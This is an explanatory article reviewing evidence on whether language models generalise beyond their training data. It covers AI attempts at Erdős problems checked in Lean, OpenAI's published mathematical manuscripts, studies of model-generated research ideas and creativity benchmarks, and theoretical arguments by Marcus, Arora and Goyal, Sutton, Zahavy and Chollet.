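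Only 13 of the 63 technically correct solutions answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The others relied on readings that made the problem easier or trivial. A verifier that checks only the logic would not catch this kind of error.

The share of new results was smaller still. In their February 2026 revision, Feng and colleagues count five of the 13 solutions as seemingly new and eight as already in the literature in the abstract, but four as new and nine as known in the full text. They had counted a sixth as new until they found it was a rediscovery. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying the source. They conclude that the problems they resolved had stayed open because of obscurity rather than difficulty.

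Problem 652 concerns the distances between points in a plane. Aletheia drew circles around some of the points and applied a published limit on how often points and curves can meet. The logic for combining these ideas was correct, but Aletheia cited a theorem that Feng and colleagues could not find and gave the wrong exponents. Replacing these with the exponents from a 1998 paper repaired the proof.

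Aletheia answered one of the two parts of Problem 1040 correctly with a simple example. Its argument for the other part failed because it relied on a published theorem that requires assumptions the problem doesn't make.

### When a computer checks every proof

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a more controlled test. It gave five models one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours, at each of 68 open conjectures that Bloom chose for their difficulty and interest. The models had no internet access, but they had mathematical software and a collection of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

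A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or different settings. These extra attempts do not count towards the benchmark score, but they show how repeatable Astra's successes were.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
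|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's lead over the other models is unlikely to be luck. It resolved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, while each of the other four models failed on both. But more attempts did not help with most of the conjectures. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining 63 and resolved none.

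The repeated successes are also some evidence that Astra was not recalling a hidden solution. Problem 126 asks how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that this number grows at least as fast as log n. Astra's four proofs contain three distinct arguments, which give growth of at least n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2). When n is a million, log n is about 14 and n^(1/2) is 1,000, ignoring constants. A model that had memorised one unpublished proof would be less likely to produce three different arguments, although Adamczewski and Bloom compared them only briefly.

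An attempt continues until Lean accepts a proof or the budget runs out, so a wrong proof cannot count as an answer. The score therefore shows how often the model succeeds, but not how well it can judge its own work, because Lean checks the proofs, much as running a program checked the code in the coding tests. Rare successes are also useful, since one verified proof is enough. Astra proved conjecture 548 in only one of three attempts, so agreement between samples would have been a poor guide to the right answer.

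The score may also understate Astra's mathematical ability. A model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes writing the proof in Lean, especially if Lean's library lacks a standard result the argument needs.

### What was new in one of the proofs?

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, concerns graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. A tree is a connected graph without closed loops. The conjecture is that a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k vertices, for any k up to n. The case k = 3 is easy, because in a graph with more than n/2 edges, two edges must share a vertex, and together they form the only tree with three vertices.

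Mathematicians had already proved many special cases. They also had an easy proof of a weaker version, which requires twice as many edges. Astra proved the full conjecture by counting the same thing in two ways.

List the vertices of the graph in every possible order. For each order, count the later vertices that share an edge with the first one. An edge can supply the first vertex in two ways, its other end can stand in any of n − 1 later positions, and the remaining vertices can follow (n − 2)! orders. Each edge therefore adds 2(n − 1)! to the count. If the graph has m edges, the total is 2m(n − 1)!. For any tree T with k vertices, Astra's proof shows by induction that

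$$2m\,(n-1)!\;\le\;C(T)+(k-2)\,n!$$

Here C(T) counts only cases in which the graph contains a copy of T. If the graph contains no copy, C(T) is zero, and dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. So a graph with more than (k − 2)n/2 edges must contain T.

Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Counting in two ways and induction are both standard techniques, so the new parts seem to be the choice of what to count and the inequality that follows from it. This is recombination in a broad sense, and it settled a question that had been open for more than 60 years. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to an existing method. Experts can take a long time to tell whether that is the case. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five and says that nobody yet properly understands how it relates to earlier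 work.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger collection of results from an unreleased model. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the collection contained 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. If each family settled one problem, the success rate would be about 9%. But some results are only partial, some families may cover several problems, and the model may have solved other problems that OpenAI left out.

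The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its main argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an internal audit found the error, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that outside experts found it.

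The three withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the manuscripts, but this figure counts only serious errors that someone has found, so it is not the error rate. According to the second Infobae article, from 29 November, about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the collection to prove correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. In October, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had been formally verified.

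One cannot estimate the errors in the unformalised results from the formalised ones, because results that are easier to write in Lean may also be easier to get right. Even with a Lean proof, mathematicians still have to assess a result's assumptions and significance, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* notes. They also have to check that the formal statement expresses the original problem, since Aletheia's technically correct solutions often answered the wrong question.

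OpenAI's few withdrawals are not comparable with the 68.5% of flawed solutions in the Gemini study, because Feng and colleagues graded nearly everything that their system accepted, whereas OpenAI published a selection. The two figures therefore don't show that the newer model rarely makes confident mistakes. A fair comparison would also count the proofs that OpenAI's model presented as finished and the company then discarded.

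### Research ideas without a quick check

Testing a new idea in biology or social science can take years, so Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to judge ideas about problems they knew well. The study started with 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the research question and its background from each paper and removed the paper's own hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed their own hypotheses.

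The researchers sent each paper's authors five of these hypotheses, and 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea. The models date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-4.1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, so the results may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

Ordinary chat models tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper, though reasoning models covered a wider range. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also reports that ideas from language models cluster more narrowly than those in human research papers. An idea can therefore be new to the scientist who receives it but nearly the same as what other models would suggest.

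All 26 models proposed null hypotheses less often than the human authors. A null hypothesis is a claim that there is no effect or relationship, for example that a drug does not improve memory. Even systems that could search the web rarely proposed one. Bao and colleagues suggest that the cause is the published literature, which contains far more positive findings than null ones. The pattern resembles the frequency effects in earlier experiments, but the study shows only what models propose unprompted, and they might produce good null hypotheses if a user asked for them.

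Nobody tested the ideas, so the ratings do not show how many were correct. The more an idea resembled a scientist's own, the more likely the scientist thought it was to be true, and the less novel it seemed. Scientists were also more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even among ideas they rated equally novel, feasible and probable.

Bao and colleagues then tested whether three models could predict the scientists' judgements, using the same rating scale. No correlation with the human ratings exceeded 0.35 on any measure, so the models' ratings explained at most about 12% of the variation. The models usually chose scores slightly above the middle of the scale and rarely gave very high or low ones.

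This habit makes some of the results look worse than they are. The table shows how often each model agreed with a scientist's ratings about which of two ideas was more novel, first when the researchers compared the model's separate ratings and then when they asked it to choose between the ideas.

| Model | Separate ratings | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 55% |
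| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 53% |

Random choices would be right 50% of the time. The scores in the first column are lower, probably because the models often gave both ideas the same rating and so picked neither. Direct choices scored higher, but they changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

People do not always agree about novelty either. In a separate set of conference reviews, two reviewers preferred the same paper 61% of the time. Bao and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the scientists' ratings, and the version for biology predicted their novelty preferences with 69% accuracy. A model can therefore learn part of what scientists consider novel, but predicting their opinions does not establish whether a hypothesis is true. The study also did not ask the models that proposed the ideas how likely each idea was to be right.

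### Blending unrelated concepts

The Kombine benchmark tests recombination more directly. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* describes its tasks, in which models must find surprising associations, analogies and blends between unrelated things and invent new concepts from their parts. According to MeteoWeb, an Italian news site, Kombine's creators compared 35 language models with 75 people in a preprint.

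In one example from the study, a mattress cover houses dust mites and a blue whale's skin houses barnacles. A vacuum cleaner removes the mites, so a model invented a grooming drone that would remove the barnacles.

Among answers that the judges considered valid, the models scored higher than people on all three tasks:

| Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Associations | 59% | 22% |
| Analogies | 53% | almost 33% |
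| Blends | 43% | just under 13% |

Most of the gap came from usefulness, because people rarely found a connection that was both valid and usable. The researchers acknowledge that their 75 participants do not represent humanity and that scientists or artists would probably have done better. Models also had trouble with usefulness in *Combinatorial Creativity* (2025), a preprint on the same kind of creativity, where they were more likely to break a usefulness requirement than to produce something unoriginal as tasks became more complex.

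Novelty was lower when Kombine compared models with each other. One in five invented concepts had at least two properties indistinguishable from those of another model's concept for the same thing. This overlap was most common in blends, the hardest task. Users of different models may therefore get similar ideas even when an answer scores high for originality.

The scores also depend on automated judges. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) explains that Kombine uses distances between texts to measure surprise and originality, and model judges to measure usefulness. Even when all three judges agreed, their verdict matched human judgement in only three-quarters of cases, though this is better than Bao and colleagues' work would suggest. If the judges tend to favour text that resembles their own, they will also overstate the models' lead over people.

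### Invented measurements

In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) make the stronger claim that language models cannot generate valid scientific data for tasks beyond a "novelty horizon". A task lies beyond it if it requires any of information from after the model's training, causal reasoning that the model did not learn, or extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data. The convex hull is the smallest region that contains all the data points and the straight line between any two points in the region.

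The evidence comes from one electrical experiment, a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. The researchers measured the real circuit and asked a language model to write a script that would generate data for it. The same model received only basic facts about the circuit in one condition and the full experimental procedure in another. In a parallel test, a model wrote out the numbers directly.

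The generated data were clearly unrealistic. Real measurements of voltage and current each contain noise, so they do not exactly fit the equation relating them to resistance. The typical mismatch was 0.00578 ohms in the experiment but about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the generated data, which is close to a computer's rounding error. The script had probably calculated one quantity from the others instead of simulating separate measurements. With the full procedure, all the generated voltages also stayed below 0.3 volts, so they missed the range where the diodes make the circuit behave unusually.

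These are real errors, and the second is more serious because the model had a description of the circuit. But one circuit cannot establish a general limit on what language models can do across science. The test also lacks a useful comparison, such as a physicist who writes a simulation from the same description without access to the circuit. Nobody can work out the exact noise in a measurement they have not made, but if the physicist's simulation reached the right voltage range and the model's did not, the result would be stronger evidence of a limitation in the model.

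The convex hull is also a poor boundary for familiar data. If the data points lie on a sphere, any new point on the sphere falls outside their convex hull, even if it is very close to an existing point, because the surface curves outwards between them. A model may therefore handle many points outside the hull well. For text, the hull also depends on how the researcher turns words into numbers.

The condition about causal reasoning is hard to test for a different reason. Any result can be explained afterward by claiming that the model had or had not learned the necessary reasoning. To avoid this, researchers would have to decide which tasks lie beyond the horizon before they see the results.

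GPT-6 Astra's proofs show why the kind of new information matters. Nobody had solved the Erdős–Sós conjecture when the test began, but the answer followed from axioms and definitions Astra already had. The measurements from a new circuit do not follow from its description in the same way. A model can estimate them and simulate realistic noise, but someone still has to run the experiment to check the estimate.

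## Is recombining learned patterns the same as generalising?

Recombination is a form of generalisation when a model correctly handles a combination that was missing from its training data, and several experiments show that this happens. Researchers disagree about how far it extends, whether it counts as discovery when there is no way to test the results, and whether it can produce new basic concepts. They disagree partly because they use "distribution" and "extrapolation" in different senses. Most of the sources present arguments rather than experiments, and the few experiments did not measure the models' confidence.

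### Inside and outside the training distribution

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published an influential criticism of neural networks. They pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity, and argued that it arises because thoughts have parts and the mind applies the same rules to those parts wherever they occur. A network can learn to handle both sentences or only one of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks do not explain systematicity unless they implement a system of symbols and rules.

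In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dates his version of the argument to 1998. He says networks can generalise within their training distribution but tend to break down outside it. His 1998 paper reported such failures in multilayer perceptrons, an early kind of network, on simple mathematics and sentence prediction. A year later, he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants made-up syllables in a pattern such as ABA. The infants could then distinguish that pattern from ABB in new syllables, which the standard networks of the time could not do.

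Marcus wrote the essay in response to *The Illusion of Thinking*, the 2025 study of puzzles such as Tower of Hanoi. He notes that Claude solved the puzzle with seven disks less than 80% of the time and almost never with eight. A constant rate of careless errors per move would not explain the drop. At such a rate, a model that solved seven disks (127 moves) 80% of the time should solve eight (255 moves) about 0.8^(255/127), or 64%, of the time. Marcus also quotes Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's lead authors, who says that giving models the solution algorithm did not help. The models therefore had trouble carrying out the method as well as finding it.

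Zhao and colleagues apply a similar argument to chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before it answers. They suggest that these steps approximate reasoning patterns from the training data. If so, the usefulness of the steps should depend on how much a question differs from that data, rather than on the model's design or size. Their letter-string models failed at every size they tried, which fits this prediction.

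The argument is hard to test on a commercial model, because outsiders do not know its training distribution. If critics treat every success as proof that the problem was inside the distribution, no result can count against their argument. Controlled experiments avoid this, and their results are mixed. Li and Webb trained networks on the same ABA and ABB patterns. Networks with a large vocabulary still did well when symbols that had always played one role switched to the other, but networks with a smaller vocabulary failed. The successes contradict the claim that networks can never generalise outside their training distribution. The failures are compatible with Fodor and Pylyshyn's point that nothing guarantees they will.

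Marcus's forecasts have a mixed record too. He expected language models to remain useful for at least a decade, especially for coding, brainstorming and writing, but not to lead directly to transformative general intelligence. It is too early to judge either forecast. He also wrote that models could write Python code to make up for their weaknesses, but not reliably. A year later, GPT-5.4 solved almost every problem in the coding-agent tests on rare languages, often with Python generators. Marcus could reply that Python is a conventional symbolic system, and that he had said language models were no substitute for conventional algorithms.

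### More combinations than examples

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) argue that models must learn combinations of skills that never appeared in their training data, because there are too many for the data to include. They assume that understanding a passage takes several skills, and that texts mix these skills at random. In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", for example, a reader needs grammar, an understanding of causes and some knowledge of demonstrations to work out who "they" are.

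Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of passages and a larger model on 5%. Joining passages in random pairs can at most double a model's error rate, so the larger model makes mistakes on no more than 10% of pairs, which is the smaller model's rate on single passages. Each pair draws on the skills of two passages, so the reasoning that showed the smaller model to be competent in most individual skills also shows the larger one to be competent in most pairs of skills.

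Published scaling laws suggest that making a model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves its excess loss, the part of the log-loss that a perfect model would avoid. The number of skills that a model can combine should then double with each tenfold increase. If a model is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens, a larger one trained on 10 trillion should be good at most combinations of eight. With 10,000 skills, the number of such combinations is

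$$\binom{10{,}000}{8}\approx 2.5\times10^{27}.$$

Even if each of the 10 trillion tokens began a passage with a different combination, the training data would contain only about one in 250 trillion of the possible combinations. The model must therefore have learned nearly all of the combinations without an example.

The proof uses a weak sense of "combine", since a joined passage may need one skill in its first half and the other in its second. Arora and Goyal also say their theory guarantees competence only on text from the data distribution, meaning the process that generates texts. That process can produce combinations that never occurred in the training data, so a new combination can still lie inside the distribution. Read this way, their argument is compatible with Marcus's.

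### Testing combinations of skills

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a test. It uses a list of 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. The test picks k skills and a topic at random, and the model must illustrate all the skills in a text on that topic, using at most k − 1 sentences. When GPT-4 had to combine four skills in a text about duelling, it wrote a narrator who declared victory as certain as an object's fall and blamed any defeat on the ground. It used four sentences instead of three, but corrected this when asked to check.

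GPT-4 graded the texts, and the researchers checked samples of its grades. The table shows how often the best of a model's three texts got full marks. In the strict version, the researchers left out the most common skills and gave no credit for a skill the text named.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
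| GPT-4, strict version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

To estimate how many of GPT-4's successes were new, Yu and colleagues calculated how many combinations its training data could have contained. If a typical skill appears in a share p_s of passages, a typical topic in a share p_t, and there are L passages, the expected number of passages with a given topic and k given skills is

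$$p_s^{\,k}\,p_t\,L.$$

They estimated from a public collection of text that p_s is at most 0.0144, p_t at most 0.0022 and L at most 50 billion. With these limits, training could have covered at most about 7% of the five-skill combinations. GPT-4 succeeded on 12% in the strict version, so at least two-fifths of its successes were new. For six skills, training could have covered at most 0.1% of the combinations and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so nearly all its successes were new.

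The calculation assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. If some skills tend to appear together, more of the combinations may have been in the training data. GPT-4's training data may also differ from the public collection.

Skill-Mix gives only a rough check of Arora and Goyal's prediction that a tenfold increase in model size doubles the number of skills a model can combine. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters began to fail at two, three and three skills respectively. This is less growth than predicted, but the models trained on the same data, while the theory assumes that data grows with model size. Writing a text that shows several skills is also easier in one respect than solving a problem in which the skills affect each other. For example, Sun and colleagues trained a model on separate mathematical skills, and it usually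 improved little on problems that needed both.

François Fleuret, a machine-learning researcher, disputes the claim that models can only repeat what people have written. He points out that they learn the distribution of text by people who had new ideas. A model that fits this text well should therefore give some probability to producing new ideas itself. But published text mostly records finished ideas rather than how people reached them. Many new ideas have also been wrong, and learning how often people had them does not enable a model to identify the right ones.

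### Why almost every new point is outside the data

Researchers often call predictions between known data points interpolation and those beyond them extrapolation. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use the standard geometric definition, under which a model interpolates only if a new point lies inside the convex hull of its training data. They argue that this almost never happens with more than about 100 dimensions.

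To see why, start with one measurement, such as the brightness of one pixel. A new value falls outside the range of N earlier ones only if it is the highest or the lowest so far, which has a probability of 2/(N + 1). With 1,000 earlier images, that is 0.2%. But if each image has 1,000 independent measurements, the chance that a new one stays within the range on all of them is

$$\left(1-\frac{2}{1001}\right)^{1000}\approx 13.5\%.$$

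An image that is out of range on even one measurement is outside the hull. Many images that are within range on every measurement are also outside it, because their combination of measurements can be extreme. For example, a person may have an ordinary height and an ordinary weight but be unusually heavy for that height.

It takes roughly 2^(d/2)/d points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball to enclose most new points. That is about 10 trillion points for 100 dimensions and 6 × 10²⁷ for 200. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) offers another way to picture this, noting that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume is in the outer 5% of the radius.

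Balestriero and colleagues also looked at a trained network's internal representation of images, which has 512 dimensions. The table shows the share of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images when the team used only 10, 20 or 30 of these dimensions.

| Images | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
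| ImageNet (photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

These results refute the idea that networks are accurate because new data falls inside the hull. They do not refute Marcus's argument, because the test images came from the same distribution as the training images, and a point can be outside the hull and still be typical of that distribution.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) objects that the number of dimensions is misleading. He compressed the last hidden layer of several small image networks from 128 dimensions to eight or fewer, and the networks still classified images about as accurately. In the compressed space, most test images were inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can make points appear to be inside the hull when they aren't. For example, every corner of a cube is outside the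 hull of the other corners, but a flat map of a high-dimensional cube can place some corners among the others.

According to both papers, being inside the hull is a poor guide to accuracy. Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to training examples was a better guide, and that its relation to accuracy was even stronger in the more accurate networks. This supports a milder version of Marcus's claim, in which accuracy falls gradually with distance from training examples. But the evidence comes from small networks that classify digits and photographs, and distance is much harder to define for a mathematical proof.

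### Generating ideas and selecting them

Reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton thinks recombination becomes discovery only when something tests the results. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he says discovery requires a system to produce different options (variation), test them (evaluation) and keep the ones that work (selective retention). Ordinary generative models produce variation, but they cannot evaluate their new outputs. Sutton notes that when these outputs are answers to factual questions, people call them hallucinations.

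Even when a model generates the same ideas, a stricter test can greatly raise the share of accepted ideas that are good. Suppose a model generates 1,000 new ideas, of which 10 are good. A test that accepts all the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones leaves about 60 ideas, of which 17% are good. A test that accepts all the good ideas but only 0.1% of the bad ones leaves about 11, of which 91% are good.

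Sutton accepts that some AI systems already make discoveries. His examples include the Go program AlphaGo, the formal proof system AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code. Each gets clear feedback from winning a game, passing a proof check or running a program. The mathematical results of 2026 fit his account. Lean checked all of GPT-6 Astra's successes on open Erdős problems, whereas people found flaws in most of the proofs Aletheia's own verifier accepted. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also improved greatly when the software kept more of what the model had worked out, which is a kind of retention.

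It is less clear which models count as "pure" generative AI. Sutton means models that do not evaluate their output while running, but a reasoning model can check its own steps. Yu and colleagues found that even in 2023 a model's second version of a text could be much better than its first, and GPT-4 seemed better at grading Skill-Mix answers than at writing them. Self-evaluation is therefore possible, though often unreliable. According to The Decoder, it is still an open question how far such systems can go beyond tasks with clear tests.

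In the abstract of a February talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) makes the broader prediction that AI will learn from its own experience instead of human data, which would let it keep acquiring new knowledge. The abstract gives no date for this, so it is too early to call the prediction right or wrong. Astra's notes and preserved reasoning let it learn during a game, but they do not continually update what the model itself knows.

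### Can recombination supply new basic concepts?

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models can work within a theory but cannot invent the basic assumptions of a new one. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. If rain always wets the grass and it has rained, we can deduce that the grass is wet. Induction means inferring that rule from many rainy days with wet grass. Abduction means starting with wet grass and proposing rain as the explanation, or proposing an entirely new rule.

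According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy concedes that models can do the easier form of abduction, which is choosing among known explanations. The harder form is inventing a cause that nobody has put into words. His main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Experiments had confirmed the equivalence of inertial and gravitational mass to about one part in a billion, and the main known problem was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers explained by proposing a hidden planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to learn from.

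Einstein imagined a person in free fall who no longer feels their own weight. He concluded that acceleration and gravity are indistinguishable from the inside, which became a basic principle of general relativity. Zahavy thinks this step depended on imagining a physical experience, and that models need a simulated world in which they can act and see the consequences. A video generator would not be enough, because it can show an apple falling only because apples usually fall in its training data.

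Zahavy's own account gives some reason to doubt that prediction errors are the only useful signal. He says Einstein was partly driven by a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts at a distance, and the field theory of electromagnetism. He also thinks a model could find such conflicts in the scientific literature. A model could therefore detect that a theory needs replacing even when it fits the data, although finding the replacement is a separate and harder task.

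*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) concludes that physical experience may be sufficient for abduction but does not seem necessary in every case. It cites Farmer's argument that a scientist can sometimes make an abductive leap by recognising that two separately developed structures are equivalent. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) extends Zahavy's question to mathematics and argues that none of induction, deduction and abduction explains on its own where new mathematical content comes from.

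*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides the jump into four steps and directly tests the first two, in which a model has to abandon its usual answer when the stated constraints rule it out and then produce a correct one. Several models could do this. But the researchers supplied the constraints, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which assumptions to keep.

Zahavy wrote in January 2026 that models could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. Nobody seems to have tested this, but Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture later that year supports his view that models can reason well from given premises. His negative prediction has not clearly failed. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls the limit debated because laboratory experiments have confirmed selected predictions from Co-Scientist, an AI system that proposes hypotheses. But a confirmed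 hypothesis can be new and useful without introducing a new basic concept, so these results do not settle the question.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes skill from intelligence, which it defines as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks require it to generalise. Chollet calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence". Two systems that solve the same puzzles equally well have equal skill, but if one needed ten examples to learn and the other ten million, the first is more intelligent.

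Driving illustrates the difference. In Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the writer recalls needing 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving test in Florida, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had over 130,000 times as much practice. The comparison is partly unfair because a teenager has already spent years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. Chollet's definition tries to account for this earlier experience, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

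Chollet's recent work still follows the 2019 definition, since ARC-AGI-3 gives higher scores to players who need fewer actions. When its reasoning was preserved, Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median successful human, so it was an efficient learner within each game. The benchmark does not count what Astra learned in training, so the result does not show that it needed less experience overall.

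Others question whether intelligence should be defined as efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence, but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test built around one class of abstract puzzles may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. Astra's success makes this objection more pressing, because evidence of general intelligence would have to include equally efficient learning on very different tasks.

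### Do people meet the same standard?

The answer depends on which people the models are compared with. Chollet compares systems with ordinary people who face an unfamiliar puzzle, while Zahavy's example is Einstein. If the test were inventing a new basic concept, almost everyone would fail, including the astronomers who looked for the hypothetical planet Vulcan. Their guess was reasonable, since a similar one had led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846.

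Marcus acknowledges that many people make mistakes on Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but argues that they often fail because their memory is limited, which does not excuse the same failures in computers. He wants AI to combine human adaptability with the reliability of machines. This is a sensible demand for a tool, but stricter than asking whether models generalise as well as people. A system can also be reliable without generalising at all, as a calculator is.

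Skill-Mix has no clear human baseline either. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to write an answer that combined four skills. When five language researchers graded answers, their grades differed from each other by more than their average differed from GPT-4's grades. Nobody has shown how well ordinary people would do with six skills, so GPT-4's score of 8% does not by itself show that it does worse than they would.

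That score does show why novelty, correctness and reliability need separate measures. In the strict six-skill test, nearly all of GPT-4's successful combinations were probably new, which suggests that a model can produce a correct combination it has never seen. But even the best of three attempts fell short of full marks on 92% of combinations, which matters to anyone who needs a correct answer every time. Marcus warns that easy tests can hide the difference between occasional and reliable success, because a model that solves Tower of Hanoi with four disks may seem to have learned a general method when it has not.
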